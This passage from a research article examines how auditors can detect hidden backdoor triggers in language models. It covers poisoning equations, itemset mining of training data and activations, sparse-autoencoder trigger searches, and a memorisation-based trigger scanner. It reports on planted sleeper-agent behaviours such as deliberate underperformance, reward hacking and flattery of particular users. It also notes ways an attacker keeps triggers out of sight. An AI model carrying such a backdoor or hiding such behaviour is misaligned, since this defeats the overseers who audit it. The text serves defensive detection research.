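n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03, and adding 100,000 closely matched clean ones gives 0.76. When the researchers used general instructions instead of ordinary number lists (q near 0), the German answers disappeared. The equation doesn't explain every result, because one model learned the trait from 50,000 poisoned examples without any clean data.

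An auditor should therefore mine the whole training mixture, but even that may not reveal the behaviour. In another of the experiments, 600 examples paired "Michael" with obsolete bird names, and 20,000 paired other names with modern ones. The rule "Michael" → obsolete name has 100% confidence and a lift of about 34, so a miner would find it easily. But no rule about bird names predicts that the trained models would also adopt a 19th-century persona when answering Michael's unrelated questions. They did so in 72% to 77% of those answers, compared with at most 10% without the clean data. In the German experiment, the training text doesn't show the behaviour, so a text miner has no target column for its rules to predict.

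### With examples of the behaviour

An auditor who has caught the model misbehaving can mine the contrast between rows with and without the behaviour. The behaviour takes the place of T:

1. Collect prompts that produced the behaviour and similar prompts that didn't, such as coding requests that led to insecure code and others that led to safe code.
2. Use only items from the prompt, because features that fire during the response may be effects of the behaviour.
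3. Find itemsets that are frequent in the first group, and compare how common they are in the second.
4. Search the remaining differences for alternatives and exceptions.

Suppose each of two words appears in 180 of 200 bad cases, and both appear together in 170. Among 2,000 controls, each word appears in 200 and the pair in 10. Each word is 9 times as common in the bad cases as in the controls, but the pair is 170 times as common, which suggests an AND. These ratios don't depend on how many controls the auditor collected, whereas a rule's confidence does.

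A search for trigger latents depends as much on the choice of controls as on the mining. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) searched for single latents that identify a trigger in Gaperon, a family of English and French language models. Gaperon's developers had planted harmless three-word Latin triggers that make the model continue an English prompt in French or German. The researchers compared triggered prompts with general training text and with ordinary requests for translation. Without the translation requests, a latent that fires when the model is about to write French could have been mistaken for a trigger detector.

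In the 8-billion-parameter model, the researchers found one latent that separated triggered prompts from controls with an F1 of 0.9989. Switching off the latents selected from the same autoencoder reduced the share of triggered prompts that the model continued in French from 82% to 3%. Another latent, from an attention layer, had a perfect F1, but changing it had no useful effect.

They also trained autoencoders on text without the triggers, as an auditor who didn't know the trigger would have to. At layer 15, the best latents had F1 scores of 82% for the French trigger and 91% for the German one. At layer 26, the best French score was only 17%. The researchers still needed triggered prompts to pick out these latents, so the audit was only partly blind.

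Sometimes an auditor can guess the behaviour without having any examples of it. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers in Llama 3.1 8B from the planted response alone. One model gave a fixed reply only when a prompt involved both fruit and snow sports. The researchers computed how each activation would have to change to make that reply more likely on ordinary prompts, then looked for latents whose directions matched the change. The top ten latents were related to snow or irrelevant. When the researchers repeated the calculation on prompts about snow, latents for fruit appeared, so the two steps together recovered the AND condition without any triggered examples.

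A slower method, which optimises a sparse combination of latents, found both parts in one step. It also let one researcher, who knew only the model's reply, identify a trigger a colleague had planted, which was astrology combined with prophetic language. But neither method worked in more realistic cases. A model trained on false documents warned people with peanut allergies about bananas, and the search starting from that warning found latents for food safety and gluten but none for peanuts. The fixed replies in the successful tests may also have made those triggers unusually easy to find.

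### With only ordinary logs

A trigger that is absent from the log has no support, so no miner can find it. Suppose a trigger needs two words that each appear in 1 context in 10,000, independently. Both appear in 1 in 10⁸. The number of contexts n that gives a 95% chance of at least one case satisfies

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁸)ⁿ = 0.95

so n is about 3 × 10⁸. One case isn't enough to mine, and a minimum support of 20 rows raises the requirement almost tenfold.

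| Words required | Frequency of the full trigger | Contexts for a 95% chance of one case | Contexts for a 95% chance of 20 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | 1 in 10⁴ | 3 × 10⁴ | 2.8 × 10⁵ |
| two | 1 in 10⁸ | 3 × 10⁸ | 2.8 × 10⁹ |
| three | 1 in 10¹² | 3 × 10¹² | 2.8 × 10¹³ |

A log of ten million contexts has about a 10% chance of containing the two-word trigger. Related words appear together more often than this, but an attacker can choose words that never appear together. If a trigger doesn't appear in n contexts, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that its frequency is below about 3/n. A rare trigger is still dangerous, because an attacker can type it at any time.

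The difficulty is reversed when the hidden condition is an exception. The model that needs a password performs badly on every multiple-choice question in an ordinary log, and it looks incapable because no row shows that it could do better.

Probes can't detect a trigger that is absent from the text either. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that linear probes detected, with an AUC above 99%, when sleeper agents were about to misbehave. This worked even with probes trained on generic contrasting statements unrelated to the trigger. Such a probe could raise an alarm when somebody enters the trigger during use, but not when run on a log of ordinary text that lacks the trigger.

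Auditing exercises show the same problem in practice. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI agent investigate them with different tools. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which uses another model to write varied openings for the target to continue. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, though in one type of model they raised the success rate for one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, from 1 in 16 runs to 8 in 16.

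The autoencoder tool read activations from 50 generic prompts, which are unlikely to activate a narrow trigger. One hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to users who work at Anthropic, and no tool that reads internal activations helped find it. With a tool that made the target model write the user's messages, the search succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs in two types of model, because the model wrote messages from users who mentioned working at Anthropic.

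Human auditors have also had mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 exercise in which three of four teams found a planted reward-hacking objective, and another in which chat access alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

### Making the model produce the missing rows

A model that writes out its own trigger gives the auditor a better log. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner on the observation that sleeper agents memorise their poisoned training examples:

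1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that come before a user's message and samples 510 continuations with different settings. Many resemble training examples.
2. It clusters the outputs, keeps strings of four to six characters that appear in at least 33% of a cluster, and joins overlapping strings.
3. It takes candidate triggers from the largest cluster. It scores each one by how little attention the rest of the prompt pays to it, how predictable it makes the output, and how far it moves the output from normal.
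4. It tests the ten best candidates on new prompts.

The second step is close to itemset mining with a minimum support of 33%. It works because triggers are almost absent from ordinary text but common in the model's memorised examples. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed hidden reply and 5 of 6 models that wrote insecure code, with no false alarms on 13 clean models.

The method looks for continuous strings in one cluster, so it would probably miss a trigger whose parts are far apart, or find only one of several alternative triggers. It also depends on memorisation, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoor they had trained.

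### Traces of partial triggers

Incomplete triggers sometimes set off the whole behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of a five-token trigger and found that a single token worked about half the time in the smallest model. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to set off. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words can also work.

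Such leaks would make ordinary logs much more useful. If either word of the two-word trigger produced the behaviour 1% of the time on its own, the behaviour would appear in about 2 contexts per million, and 1.5 million contexts would give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Leakage varies greatly between triggers. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026), prompts without the trigger produced the planted behaviour 28% to 29% of the time when the trigger was a short medical phrase, but 0% to 18% of the time when it was a longer, formatted phrase. An attacker can also train the model to behave normally on prompts that nearly match the trigger.

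A partial trigger may affect the model's internal features even if it doesn't set off the behaviour. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that attention heads in the first 10% to 20% of layers assemble Gaperon's nine-token French trigger at its last position, so information about each part must reach that position. But a log of feature activations can easily miss a partial trigger. The ReLU neuron described earlier, which adds two inputs and subtracts 1, outputs 0 whether one part is present or neither is. Only its score before the ReLU, which rises from −1 to 0, shows that one part has brought it closer to firing.

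Haselhorst and colleagues provide the best evidence that prompts that nearly match a model's hidden trigger measurably affect its activations. They trained a clean model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then measured where the two still differed. Those prompts were unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model had little chance to learn the hidden computation. One suspect model had a backdoor triggered by expressions of obsession with Harry Potter. Across 518 groups of test prompts, the difference between the two models was 6.1 standard deviations above average for ordinary questions about Harry Potter and 2.7 above average for expressions of obsession with other fiction.

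Another backdoor required both a claim of working for the government and a request for a policy position. Its near misses scored 3.7 and its full trigger 7.0, the smallest gap among the eight backdoored models. The researchers had trained both backdoors with near misses as counterexamples, and this training had not erased the traces. They had also included a few groups close to the triggers in the test set, which made detection easier than in a random collection. They don't expect ordinary text to reveal a trigger that is an arbitrary string, because such strings have no related prompts.

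These scores come from full activations, and nobody knows how much of the signal would survive in an on/off log. A latent that fires on half of a trigger is weak evidence, because every model has latents for ordinary words. The evidence would be stronger if the latent responded more to the suspected part than to similar words, and more in the suspect model than in a clean copy. Both differences would have to hold on new text and after correction for the number of words tested. Finding the rest of the trigger would be decisive. An auditor could keep the suspected part in the prompt and search for a second part that produces the behaviour, as Qin and colleagues did with snow and fruit.

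### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have applied itemset mining or concept lattices to the activations of a backdoored language model. A direct test would need models with known triggers and an analyst who doesn't know them:

1. **Train the models.** Fine-tune copies of a small open model with triggers of all four forms, including near misses with normal responses. Train clean copies on the same text without the triggers.
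2. **Make the logs.** Train the autoencoders on trigger-free text. Build logs in which 0, 1, 5, 20 or 100 rows contain the full trigger, with many more rows containing its parts. Keep some logs without behaviour labels, to represent an auditor who has only ordinary logs.
3. **Mine them.** Run itemset mining with covering and exception search, and build lattices from a shortlist of latents. Compare these with the best single latent, a decision tree and Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner.
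4. **Test the formulas.** Write new prompts that satisfy each recovered formula and count how often the behaviour appears. Count any trigger reported for a clean copy as a false alarm.

The logs with no full triggers would show whether mining can use partial traces. If mining found more of the planted parts in the backdoored models than in the clean copies, those traces would be real. The logs with 20 or 100 full triggers would show whether combinations are worth mining. Antoun and colleagues' nearly perfect latent suggests that a model may already combine a trigger's parts into one feature by the middle layers. If so, a simple ranking of latents would find that feature, and mining would mainly help identify which earlier features or words activate it.
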